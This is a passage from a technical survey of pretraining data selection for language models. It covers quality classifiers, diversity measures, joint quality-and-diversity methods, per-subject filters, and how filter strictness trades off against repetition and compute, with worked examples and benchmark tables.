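where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model trained on each dataset. If training always found the best possible model, this could hardly happen, because nothing beats training on the same kind of text as the test. With real training it can, because a model may learn faster from clean text. A developer with enough of that clean text would then have no reason to train on the dirty data, even to predict dirty data.

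To try the test on data with a known amount of damage, the researchers built versions of RedPajama-V2 in which they shuffled the tokens in different shares of the documents. Models trained on less-shuffled versions mostly had a lower loss on more-shuffled ones. The model trained on completely unshuffled text did not have this advantage on shuffled documents, which makes sense because its training data contained none. A model needs only a few shuffled documents to learn to predict the rest, because there is little to learn from them beyond which words occur together. After that, another clean document helps more than another shuffled one.

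The researchers repeated this with models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and fitted curves to predict the losses at other sizes. The pattern stayed mostly the same for larger models, but with more training data, cleaner text did better in a narrower range of cases. This fits the general finding that junk matters less when training is long, and it means a small, short test could overstate the benefit of cleaning for a long run.

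Sorting documents by a quality classifier produced no such order. The classifier used OpenOrca, the collection of instructions and answers, as its reference set. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided the pool into bands by score, models trained on the middle bands predicted the bottom 30% of documents better than models trained on those documents did. The same was true of the top 5%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier. Shuffling leaves the mix of subjects unchanged, while a classifier's bands differ in subject and style. A model trained on tutorials is unlikely to be the best at predicting recipes. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may do well because they are more diverse.

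## Selection methods that keep variety

A filter that scores pages one at a time gives two nearly identical chapters on photosynthesis the same high score, even though a model learns little from the second after training on the first. Diversity is a property of a whole set, so selecting for it means comparing documents with one another. This takes more compute than sorting pages by score, and developers first have to decide how to measure diversity.

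### Measures of diversity

Labels are the easiest measure to interpret. A classifier gives each page a topic, such as health or sport, and sometimes a format, such as a news report or a forum thread. Developers then compare each label's share of the data before and after filtering. In *QuaDMix*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) kept the 5% of web pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highest, and the shares of health, jobs and education rose sharply. However, labels don't measure variation within a category, so ten thousand articles about one diet count the same as ten thousand health articles about different illnesses.

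Embedding clusters give finer categories without a fixed list. An algorithm groups documents whose embedding vectors are close together, often into 10,000 clusters or more. The number of clusters is arbitrary, though, and one cluster can still contain hundreds of versions of the same product page.

To find redundancy inside a cluster, researchers measure distances between individual documents. A document adds little if its nearest neighbour is almost identical. The average distance between all pairs is less informative, because a corpus made of two tight groups far apart has a high average but contains only two kinds of text.

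The Vendi score estimates how many distinct documents a set effectively contains. For $n$ documents, let $K$ be the table of their pairwise similarities, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

The score is 1 for $n$ copies of one page and $n$ for $n$ completely unrelated pages. It is about 2 for two tight groups of equal size.

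A leverage score measures how much one more document would add to a set. Let $X$ be a matrix whose rows are the vectors of the $n$ documents selected so far, each of length 1, and let $z$ be the vector of a candidate. Its leverage score is

$$\ell(z) = z^\top\left(\tfrac{1}{n}X^\top X + \gamma I\right)^{-1} z = \sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{s_i + \gamma}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of the selected text along direction $i$, $z_i$ is the candidate's component in that direction, and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A candidate scores high if it points in a direction that few selected documents share. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* proves that the score equals the relative increase in a determinant, which you can picture as the squared volume that the document vectors span.

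Suppose the space has three directions, and 90% of the selected text lies along a biology direction and 10% along a plumbing direction. Another biology page scores about 1.1, another plumbing page about 10, and a page in the unused third direction $1/\gamma$. The paper recommends $\gamma = 1/(100d)$ for $d$ dimensions, which makes the last score 300.

That last page could be a recipe or a string of random characters, because the formula doesn't measure usefulness. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so a set of junk pages with such vectors would get nearly the highest possible Vendi score. Whether real junk scores this high depends on the embedding model, which might put all random strings in one tight cluster. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2026) ran into a milder form of the problem in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via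 Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*. Rewarding diversity made their method select extremely low-quality text, so they first removed the 40–50% of pages with the lowest quality scores.

Page length also distorts the measures. Many embedding models average over the words of a page, which makes long pages look alike. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Spokes* that pages selected for diverse embeddings averaged 827 tokens, compared with 1,230 for a random sample.

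In the leverage-score paper's comparison, text chosen by DCLM's classifier scored as more diverse than a random sample on all seven measures, with a Vendi score of 179 against 168. This conflicts with the paper's argument that quality filters cause diversity to collapse. Perhaps the random sample contained more adverts and boilerplate, which resemble one another. A filter can therefore narrow the range of subjects while raising a numerical measure of diversity.

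### Six documents and three selections

Suppose a developer can keep three of these six documents. All the numbers are invented, and quality runs from 0 to 5.

| Document | Quality |
|---|---|
| Photosynthesis chapter A | 5.0 |
| Photosynthesis chapter B | 4.8 |
| Photosynthesis chapter C | 4.6 |
| Thread about a leaking tap | 3.0 |
| Recipe for lentil soup | 2.5 |
| Random strings | 0.0 |

The chapters have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to the thread and the recipe. The thread and the recipe have a similarity of 0.1 to each other, and the random strings have a similarity of 0 to everything. Let $Q$ be the average quality divided by 5, and let $D$ be 1 minus the average similarity of the three possible pairs. A joint score is $aQ + (1-a)D$, where $a$ is the weight on quality.

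| Selection | $Q$ | $D$ | Joint score, $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters A, B and C | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Thread, recipe, random strings | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Chapter A, thread, recipe | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Chapter A, thread, random strings | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Selecting for quality alone gives three versions of the same lesson, while selecting for diversity alone gives the thread, the recipe and the random strings. Weighting quality and diversity equally gives one version of the lesson, the thread and the recipe, which is probably what the developer wanted.

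The result depends on the weight. At $a = 0.8$, a second chapter replaces the recipe. At $a = 0.2$, the random strings replace the recipe, because the set scores 0.85 with them and 0.81 with the recipe. If a loose quality filter removes the random strings first, the chapter, the thread and the recipe score highest together at both 0.2 and 0.5. This is why Fan and colleagues' preliminary cut helps.

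### Selecting for diversity alone

Semantic deduplication extends deduplication from copied wording to similar meaning. SemDeDup, a method from 2023, clusters the document vectors and removes documents that are too close to others in their cluster. In two recent comparisons it did no better than random selection:

- Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. SemDeDup lowered average accuracy on 12 benchmarks from 44.9% with plain FineWeb to 43.8%.
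- Lee and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks stayed at 52.5% for text from DCLM and fell from 45.1% to 44.0% for FineWeb.

Fan and colleagues found redundant documents among both good and bad pages, so a method that ignores quality removes pages of both kinds. Lee and colleagues set SemDeDup to discard half the data, and discarding less might do less harm.

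Density sampling makes documents less likely to enter the corpus if many others are similar to them. It divides the space of document vectors into cells with random planes and counts the documents in each cell. It repeats this with many sets of planes and averages the counts to estimate the density around each document. The chance of keeping a document is inversely proportional to this estimate, so a page with 10,000 neighbours is a tenth as likely to be kept as a page with 1,000.

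*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva et al., 2024) introduced density sampling and compared 19 selection techniques. Models trained on density-sampled data could match those trained on the full dataset. The best quality-based method, AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a page would be useful for training, could produce models that outperformed those trained on the full dataset.

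Leverage-score sampling selects documents whose vectors point in directions that the documents already chosen don't cover. It works through the corpus in batches of 1,024 documents. In each batch, it picks a few documents at random, then repeatedly computes the leverage scores of the rest and adds the highest-scoring ones until it has the required share of the batch. On one crawl of web text, this took 3 hours, compared with 217 for DiSF, an older method that recomputes a large matrix for every candidate.

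The researchers used several methods to select 40% of a web corpus and trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. They measured average accuracy on seven benchmarks and loss on programming tasks, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Selection method | Benchmark accuracy | Bits per byte on code |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.7% | 2.73 |
| Density sampling | 48.0% | not reported |
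| DiSF | 48.4% | not reported |
| Leverage-score sampling | 48.9% | 2.56 |
| DCLM's quality classifier | 50.2% | 2.67 |

The quality classifier did best on the benchmarks, and leverage-score sampling did best on code. The paper says quality filtering caused a collapse on code, but this overstates the result, because the classifier's text did better on code than the random sample. When code files made up 30% of the training data, the gap between the two methods on code narrowed, with results of 0.62 and 0.64.

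The smaller differences in accuracy may be noise. When the researchers kept 50% of the corpus instead of 40%, density sampling fell slightly below random selection, and leverage-score sampling's lead over random selection shrank from 1.3 points to 0.5.

### Why the highest-scoring text can be a poor choice

Training on only the highest-scoring text can produce a worse model than sampling from a wider pool, so a quality score is not a complete measure of usefulness. In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored the Nemotron-CC corpus and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on 100 billion tokens. They drew the tokens from pools ranging from the top-scoring 100 billion to the top 900 billion, and the smallest pool gave the worst model. Repetition can't be the reason, because every pool was large enough for a single pass. Samples from the smaller pools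 were also more alike, which suggests that a lack of variety hurt the model.

ODiS, a method from He and colleagues, combines several kinds of high-scoring text. A large language model rates sample pages on 11 qualities, including coherence, depth of knowledge and practical value. Many of these ratings are correlated, so ODiS uses principal component analysis to replace them with uncorrelated scores, each a weighted sum of the 11 ratings. It then trains a small model to predict each of the first four new scores, and takes a quarter of the training text from the pages that rank highest on each. The four selections overlap by only about 2%.

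ODiS averaged about 66% on five benchmarks, compared with 63% for random selection. Selecting the text with the highest average on the same four scores gave about 60%. Two of the paper's experiments appear to use the same ODiS settings, but their results differ by 0.7 points, so the gain over random selection looks real but its exact size is uncertain.

ODiS may not select the best text "in different ways", despite what the paper's title implies. A component is a weighted sum whose weights can be negative, so a page might score high on the second component because it has practical value and little depth. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so reversing its ranking would be just as valid mathematically. Part of the gain may therefore come from admitting pages that an ordinary quality score would reject.

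### Joint objectives for quality and diversity

#### QuaDMix

Liu and colleagues wrote a sampling rule with adjustable settings and searched for the settings that gave the best small models. Three scorers rate each page: FineWeb-Edu's, DCLM's and AskLLM. A classifier also sorts the pages into 26 subject domains. Within each domain, a weighted sum of the three ratings ranks the pages from $r = 0$ (best) to $r = 1$ (worst). The expected number of copies of a page in the selected data is

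$$S(r) = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{2}{1 + e^{-k(\omega - r)}}\right)^{\eta} + \varepsilon & \text{if } r \le \omega \\[2mm] \varepsilon & \text{if } r > \omega. \end{cases}$$

The cut-off is $\omega$, and $k$ and $\eta$ control how much more often the best pages appear than those near the cut-off. Pages below the cut-off are included at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$. With $\omega = 0.05$, $k = 100$, $\eta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the best page appears about twice, a page at the cut-off appears once, and a page below it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing.

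Each domain has its own four settings and three scorer weights, which makes 182 values in total. To choose them, the team trained 3,000 tiny models of a million parameters each with random values, then fitted a statistical model to predict the loss from the values. They used it to compare 100,000 candidate sets and averaged the ten with the lowest predicted loss. Training the tiny models took about 3,000 GPU hours, more than the roughly 2,300 for the main model, which had 530 million parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

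QuaDMix averaged 39.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 32.3% for random selection and 37.4% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone. A second version averaged 39.5%, and the paper's abstract reports its gain of 7.2 percentage points over random selection as a "7.2%" improvement. The team tuned that version on training questions from five of the nine benchmarks, so its score is weak evidence of performance on other tasks.

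Most of QuaDMix's gain seems to come from combining the scorers, rather than from balancing the domains. With only one scorer, QuaDMix could still balance the domains, but did about as well as simply keeping that scorer's highest-rated pages:

| Scorer | Highest-rated pages | QuaDMix with that scorer |
|---|---|---|
| AskLLM | 35.5% | 35.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| DCLM | 36.7% | 37.3% |

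Admitting more varied text also lowered accuracy, from 39.0% with 30 billion selected tokens to 36.8% with 90 billion and 35.1% with 180 billion. The smallest selection scored highest even though the model trained on it about 17 times.

#### DATAMASK

Fan and colleagues' method, DATAMASK, optimises a score like the one in the six-document example. For a selection $U$ of $S$ documents with quality scores $q_i$ and vectors $z_i$, it maximises

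$$f(U) = a\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i \in U} q_i \;-\; (1-a)\,\frac{1}{2S^2}\sum_{i \in U}\sum_{j \in U}\cos(z_i, z_j).$$

The first term is the average quality, and the second is a penalty for similar documents. Trying every possible selection is out of the question. Adding documents one at a time is also too slow, taking up to 78 hours for 100,000 documents with one of the diversity measures. DATAMASK instead learns a number for each document, its logit, which determines how likely the document is to enter the selection:

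1. After removing pages of very low quality, the program sets higher starting logits for better pages. It works on blocks of a million documents.
2. It draws 128 random selections, called masks, using the current logits.
3. It computes $f$ for each selection.
4. It raises the logits of documents that appear in better-than-average selections and lowers those in worse ones.
5. It repeats the last three steps about 10,000 times, then draws the final selection.

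If $L$ stands for the logits, $M_j$ for the $j$-th of $G$ selections and $f_j$ for its score, step 4 is

$$L \leftarrow L + \frac{\text{step size}}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{f_j - \mu}{\sigma}\,\nabla_L \log P(M_j \mid L),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. This is the policy gradient method from reinforcement learning, with a selection of documents in the place of an action.

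The quality score is the sum of DCLM's rating, FineWeb-Edu's rating, and a rating of similarity to pages that Wikipedia cites. With $a = 0.5$, the team selected about a tenth of FineWeb. The selection took 15 hours on 384 GPUs, while training the 1.5-billion-parameter model took about two days.

That model averaged 48.1% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for plain FineWeb and 46.9% for DCLM's classifier. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, averaged 52.6%, compared with 50.7% for plain FineWeb and 52.2% for DCLM's classifier. Much of the advantage comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, where the smaller model's accuracy rose from 35.2% with plain FineWeb to 47.3%. On the other 11 tests, the smaller model averaged 48.1%, against 48.0% for the best competing dataset, and the larger one averaged 51.8%, against 52.0% for DCLM's classifier.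 The similarity to Wikipedia's references may explain why the gain is concentrated in TriviaQA. Both models scored lower on HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations, than with plain FineWeb.

Diversity contributed to the joint method's results. With $a = 1$, which leaves only the combined quality score, the results were worse than the joint method's but still better than FineWeb-Edu's.

Fan and colleagues also ran a long test on especially repetitive text. They split FineWeb into 10,000 clusters, took 500 at random (about 500 billion tokens) and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 400 billion tokens. The model trained on the top 20% by quality improved faster at first, but the model trained on the raw text caught up and, according to the paper's main text, ended up better. The model trained on a subset of the same size chosen by joint selection performed best.

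The top 20% was about 100 billion tokens, so training repeated it about four times, while the raw text was large enough for a single pass. The raw text may have caught up because of its variety or because it didn't repeat. The advantage of joint selection over the top 20% is better evidence for variety, because the two selections were the same size. Selecting from all of FineWeb made repetition unnecessary, and FineWeb-Edu still finished ahead of the unfiltered text after 400 billion tokens.

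#### Spokes

Spokes measures how similar documents are by their effect on training. It uses a small language model to compute a gradient for each document, which is the change to the model's parameters that would best reduce its loss on that text. Two documents are similar if their gradients point in the same direction. Lee and colleagues use only the last two layers of the model and compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers. In a test on 200,000 documents, 95.5% of the final selection was the same as with 17,920 numbers per gradient.

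Each document $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 1. With quality scores $q_i$ from FineWeb-Edu's classifier and compressed gradients $z_i$, Spokes maximises

$$a \log \sum_i w_i q_i + (1-a)\log \text{Vendi}(K_w), \qquad (K_w)_{ij} = \sqrt{w_i w_j}\,\cos(z_i, z_j).$$

At each step, the program multiplies every weight by $e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_i$ is the slope of the negative objective with respect to that weight. Documents that would improve the objective therefore gain weight. The program then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. After fewer than 20 steps, it keeps the documents with the largest weights.

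The team kept about half of two web corpora and trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

| Selection method | DCLM text, 10 benchmarks | FineWeb text, 10 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5% | 45.1% |
| Diversity only | 52.9% | 45.6% |
| Quality only | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Both | 54.0% | 46.5% |

Using both criteria gave the best results on both corpora, even though it lowered the average quality score from 3.18 to 2.95. This is the best-controlled comparison of the joint methods, because the quality-only and joint selections use scores from the same quality classifier. However, the 1.9-point gap on FineWeb is misleading because most of it comes from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where quality-only selection scored 49.5% and joint selection 63.7%. Always answering "yes" would score about 62%. Without BoolQ, the gap is about 0.6 points on FineWeb and 0.9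 on DCLM.

The optimisation took about 8 GPU hours, compared with 576 for each training run. But the small model first has to compute a gradient for every document, which Lee and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

The joint methods may well help a little on ordinary benchmarks, which mostly test school science, common sense, factual recall and reading comprehension. Quality classifiers already favour these kinds of tasks, so better results on them don't show that a model has improved on text unlike its selected training data, such as tweets in a dialect. The tests on programming tasks come closer to showing this, but they cover only one kind of text.

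### Separate filters for separate subjects

Developers can also keep variety by applying different rules to different kinds of pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection's engineers avoided losing the 80–88% of Beam's selected technical web text that the usual rules would have removed. Three small classifiers score every page for mathematics, code and STEM (other science and technology), in that order, and the page goes into the first group whose threshold it passes. The remaining pages go into an English or a non-English group. Each group then has its own deduplication and filters.

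| Group | Tokens after deduplication | Share the rules removed | Share the quality classifier then removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.55 trillion | 45% | no classifier | 0.30 trillion |
| Code | 1.17 trillion | 18% | 52% | 0.46 trillion |
| STEM | 3.99 trillion | 15% | 32% | 2.29 trillion |
| Other English | 46.96 trillion | 68% | 55% | 6.69 trillion |

For code, the second filter removes a page only if it both has a low quality score and breaks a rule, so an odd layout alone isn't enough to exclude it.

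To design the rules, the engineers had a language model grade a few thousand pages from each group from 0 to 4. A program then tried many simple rules, and the engineers read what the leading ones would remove and keep. They applied the best rule, recalculated the results for the remaining pages, and continued until further rules gained too little. To compare rules, they used a measure called filter efficiency:

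$$e = \frac{\bar q_{\text{kept}} - \bar q_{\text{all}}}{r}.$$

Here $\bar q_{\text{all}}$ is the average grade before filtering, $\bar q_{\text{kept}}$ is the average grade of the remaining text, and $r$ is the share of tokens removed. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule removes pages with too few letters. Among ordinary English pages, it removes 20% of the tokens and raises the average grade from 1.5 to 1.8, so its efficiency is $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$. Among mathematics pages, it removes 50% of the tokens, including many good pages full of formulas, and the average grade falls from 2.0 to 1.6, so its efficiency is $-0.4/0.5 = -0.8$. In an unpartitioned pool with far more ordinary English than mathematics, the rule would still look good, because the gain on the English pages would outweigh the loss on the mathematics pages.

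Efficiency does not penalise large cuts as much as the division by $r$ suggests. If $\bar q_{\text{removed}}$ is the average grade of the removed text, the same formula becomes

$$e = \frac{\bar q_{\text{all}} - \bar q_{\text{removed}}}{1 - r}.$$

If two rules remove equally bad text, the one that removes more of it has the higher efficiency. The measure also ignores variety, so a rule that deletes all repair threads looks efficient if the language model gives them low grades.

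Partitioning protects only subjects that have their own group. A thread about a leaking tap still competes with all other English pages, and only 14% of that group's deduplicated tokens passed both filters, compared with 57% for STEM. The 80–88% figure measures how much text the usual rules would remove, but it doesn't measure how much worse a model would be without that text.

### Recovering useful text

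Even a filter designed for one subject rejects some useful pages, as the Turkish corpus team found when they read what they had planned to discard. Nobody can read billions of rejected pages, but developers can label the low-scoring ones by topic and format to narrow the search. A person or a language model then judges a small sample from each combination of topic and format, and the developers recover the combinations with many useful pages.

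For example, suppose that 5% of 10 million low-scoring pages are useful, but that 60% of the 200,000 forum threads about home repair are. (These numbers are invented too.) Recovering all the threads would add 120,000 useful pages and 80,000 useless ones. The developers would have to recover 2.4 million pages at random to find as many useful ones. Judging 100 threads would be enough to estimate the 60% to within about 10 points. However, the method can't find a good page in a category where nearly everything is bad.

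Reflection's engineers used topic and format labels to improve the classifier itself. They sampled rare formats more heavily when choosing pages for their language model to label, which gave the classifier more training examples of those formats.

When a page mixes useful text with junk, a filter can remove just the junk instead of dropping the whole page. For example, dropping a page that has a 300-word recipe among 900 words of menus, adverts and comments would lose the recipe, while keeping all of it would mean training on three times as much junk as recipe. Reflection's pipeline for scanned documents similarly removes blank, repetitive and nearly uninformative pages and joins the rest in their original order, but it discards the whole document if more than 10% of its pages contain repetition.

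There is some evidence that cleaning web pages improves models. ProX, a 2024 method, uses a small language model to write a short cleaning program for each page, for example to delete certain lines. Fan and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on FineWebPro, a 100-billion-token sample of FineWeb refined with ProX. FineWebPro beat every other dataset except their own, averaging 47.2% on the 12 benchmarks compared with 44.9% for plain FineWeb. This is more impressive because the model must have read the small sample at least four times. But ProX also removes some pages entirely, so cleaning may not account for the whole gain.

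Other methods have a language model rewrite the page, which can fix muddled text that deletion can't. Rewriting is riskier for both accuracy and variety than deletion, which leaves the remaining text in its author's own words. The model may add content, as it did when Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewritten page on binary code gained a recommendation to teachers, and it may make different writers sound alike.

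## How strict a filter should be for a given amount of data and compute

After choosing a selection method, a developer still has to decide how much text to keep. The best share to keep depends on the length of the training run, because a run that uses more tokens than the filtered corpus contains has to repeat text.

### Counting the repeats

Suppose a pool contains $P = 10$ trillion tokens and a developer has enough compute to train on $D = 4$ trillion. If a filter keeps a share $k$ of the pool, the training run goes through the kept text $D/(kP)$ times.

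| Share kept | Text left | Passes in a run of 4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 trillion tokens | 20 |
| 13% | 1.3 trillion tokens | 3.1 |
| 45% | 4.5 trillion tokens | 0.9 |

The loosest filter keeps half a trillion more tokens than training uses. The developer might as well discard the worst half trillion, so avoiding repetition is no reason to keep more than 40% of this pool. Below 40%, a stricter filter raises the average score of the text but means repeating more of it.

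### What a repeated token is worth

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4 to measure how much repeating data hurts performance. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on 44 billion tokens four times, had a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Accuracy on downstream tasks also didn't differ significantly up to about four passes.

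To describe the decline after that, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for $D'$, the number of fresh tokens that would have given the same loss. For $U$ different tokens and $R$ repeats after the first pass,

$$D' = U + U R^\star \left(1 - e^{-R/R^\star}\right), \qquad R^\star \approx 15.$$

Another repeated token is worth 82% of a fresh one at the end of the fourth pass and 37% at the end of the sixteenth. $D'$ never exceeds $16U$, however long training continues.

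Applied to the 10-trillion-token pool, the formula gives these values of $D'$, in trillions of tokens, for runs of three lengths:

| Share kept | Run of 0.4 trillion | Run of 4 trillion | Run of 40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.39 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 13% | 0.40 | 3.8 | 18.1 |
| 45% | 0.40 | 4.0 | 32.1 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 4.0 | 37.2 |

In the shortest run, the 2% filter beats the 13% filter if its text is even 2% more valuable per token. In the middle run, the text has to be 1.6 times as valuable, and in the longest run 5.7 times. Neither the filter nor the text has changed, only the length of the run. (Treating quality as a fixed multiplier is a simplification, and the multiplier itself probably changes with the size of the model.)

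The formula is also limited because it can't describe runs in which repetition harms the model. Some of the models that went through their data 44 times got worse midway through training. Another limit is that the formula was derived from training runs on C4, which is already fairly clean.

Repeating data can still be worthwhile for a developer with compute to spare. With only 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their lowest loss from models with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes as a normal one-pass run. This cut the loss by more than half but took thousands of times as much compute.

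A filter that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute can give a worse model than other filters when the text is fixed and compute is unlimited. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) calls this second setting "data-constrained, compute-rich", and notes that a developer can use the extra compute for more passes over the text, a larger model or different regularisation.

### Early evidence against very strict filters

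A strict filter can also do harm without any extra repetition. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao of the research group EleutherAI tested the kind of classifier that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. He trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on data filtered at six settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. He ran the stricter filters on more raw text so that every training set was 40 gigabytes. As the filter got stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. On almost every task, the strictest filter did not produce the best model.

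Gao blamed Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. The classifier had learned to recognise pages linked on Reddit, so a strict cut selected text with the surface features of those pages. To check this, Gao trained another classifier to tell books from Reddit-linked pages and applied it to the filtered sets. The share of book-like documents stayed about level until the filter discarded roughly 60% of the pool, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier.

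This fits the earlier account of reference-set classifiers, in which a strict cut discards good text that doesn't resemble the reference set. But the match with the task scores is loose. Accuracy on LAMBADA, whose passages resemble the books, did not fall until the filter discarded about 20 percentage points more of the pool. Several of the 13 tasks were also too hard for these models to show any trend.

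In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that the best filtering threshold depends on compute. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose image and caption an existing model scores as most similar. After training on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data had an average accuracy on 18 tasks 7.5 points higher than the model trained on the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million samples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool was more accurate. By then, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times and each pair in the full pool three or four times.

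Other thresholds showed the same pattern. In runs of 32 million samples, keeping the top 10–20% of pairs worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. In runs of 640 million, the order was reversed.

Goyal and colleagues model the error after $n$ samples as $y = an^b + d$, with $b$ negative. The more negative $b$ is, the faster the data reduces the error. They assume that $b$ shrinks towards zero each time the model sees the same sample again:

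$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau},$$

where $k$ is the number of earlier viewings and $\tau$ is the number of repeats that halves the sample's usefulness. Each slice of the data gets its own $b$ and $\tau$, so a developer can estimate them from separate runs and predict the result of any combination of slices. The best slice starts with the most useful samples, but in a long run its tenth repeat may be worth less than the first reading of a mediocre slice.

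The crossing at 35 repeats doesn't apply to language models. CLIP learns by comparing the pairs in a batch with one another, so a pool ten times as large offers a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that the crossing could therefore come much later in a larger pool. Developers also usually train CLIP models for 30 or 40 passes over the data, far more than is normal for text.

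### Ten passes over the best tenth

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on text in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* and found that strict filtering worked better. DCLM-Baseline contains roughly the top tenth of documents from a larger set filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, so for a fixed number of training tokens, a developer can train on the larger set once or on DCLM-Baseline ten times. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave a higher CORE score (DCLM's average over 22 tasks) across compute budgets that differed by orders of magnitude.

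The result depended on the training recipe. Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, has to be stronger when data repeats. These are CORE scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline:

| Passes over the data | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
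| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

With the usual weight decay, the result is 0.061 worse after ten passes over the data than after one. Doubling the weight decay removes more than half of that gap. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of passes, but the table supports this only roughly, since the rule would put the best value for ten passes at about three times the usual one.

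Models trained on more tokens per parameter could repeat DCLM-Baseline more times before performing worse than models trained on one pass over the larger dataset. With the number of training tokens fixed, larger models could repeat it fewer times before this happened.

The comparison somewhat favors the strict filter. DCLM's developers had compared classifiers by their CORE scores, so CORE measures in-distribution performance for this dataset. More importantly, training made only one pass over the larger set. That is the right test for a developer with a fixed compute budget, but a developer with more compute could repeat the larger set too. Fang and colleagues say that when data is much scarcer than compute, a few passes over the larger set would probably beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

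### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues tested that case in May 2026 and also included an unfiltered pool. They started with a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's Common Crawl pool and applied five filters to it. Three were single rules from the DCLM pipeline, and the other two were the pipeline's reproduction of RefinedWeb and the full DCLM-Baseline filter. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss at any model size and training length.

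| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words (at least two common English words) | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition (Gopher's limits) | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

A run of 10 billion tokens goes through the pool 15 times, the RefinedWeb text about 115 times and the DCLM-Baseline text about 710 times.

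The researchers trained models of several sizes on each dataset, with a separate run for each training length, and measured the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered pool had a higher loss than models trained on any filtered dataset except DCLM-Baseline, even after 100 billion training tokens, and the gap showed no sign of closing. At 330 million parameters or more, the pool gave a lower loss than all five filters once training was long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. A billion-parameter model trained on the pool had the lowest loss.

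When Mohri and colleagues plotted the best loss against compute, the pool went from the worst dataset at low compute to the best at high compute. At every level of compute, at least two other datasets did better than the text from the repetition filter. Results on three easy benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

The researchers repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than in the RefinedWeb sample, in case 14 million was too little text for any model. The pool and the looser filters still performed better than DCLM-Baseline.

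The comparison with the English filter is perhaps the most surprising, because all three test sets are in English. Every page that the filter kept was also in the pool, so the difference must come from the other 72% of tokens. The models may have learned something useful from that text, either because the language classifier had rejected some English pages or because text in other languages helps with English. The text may also have regularised the models by keeping them from overfitting the English pages. Mohri and colleagues raise both possibilities for low-quality text in general and point out that they lead to different advice. A developer who adds synthetic data should still want the text eventually if it is useful in itself, but if it mainly regularises, synthetic text might do that better.

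The experiments with added junk, described earlier, show that training on random strings does little harm to a large enough model. The filter comparison also shows that training on text that filters usually discard can help more than further repeats of the text they keep.

### The forecast for all of Common Crawl

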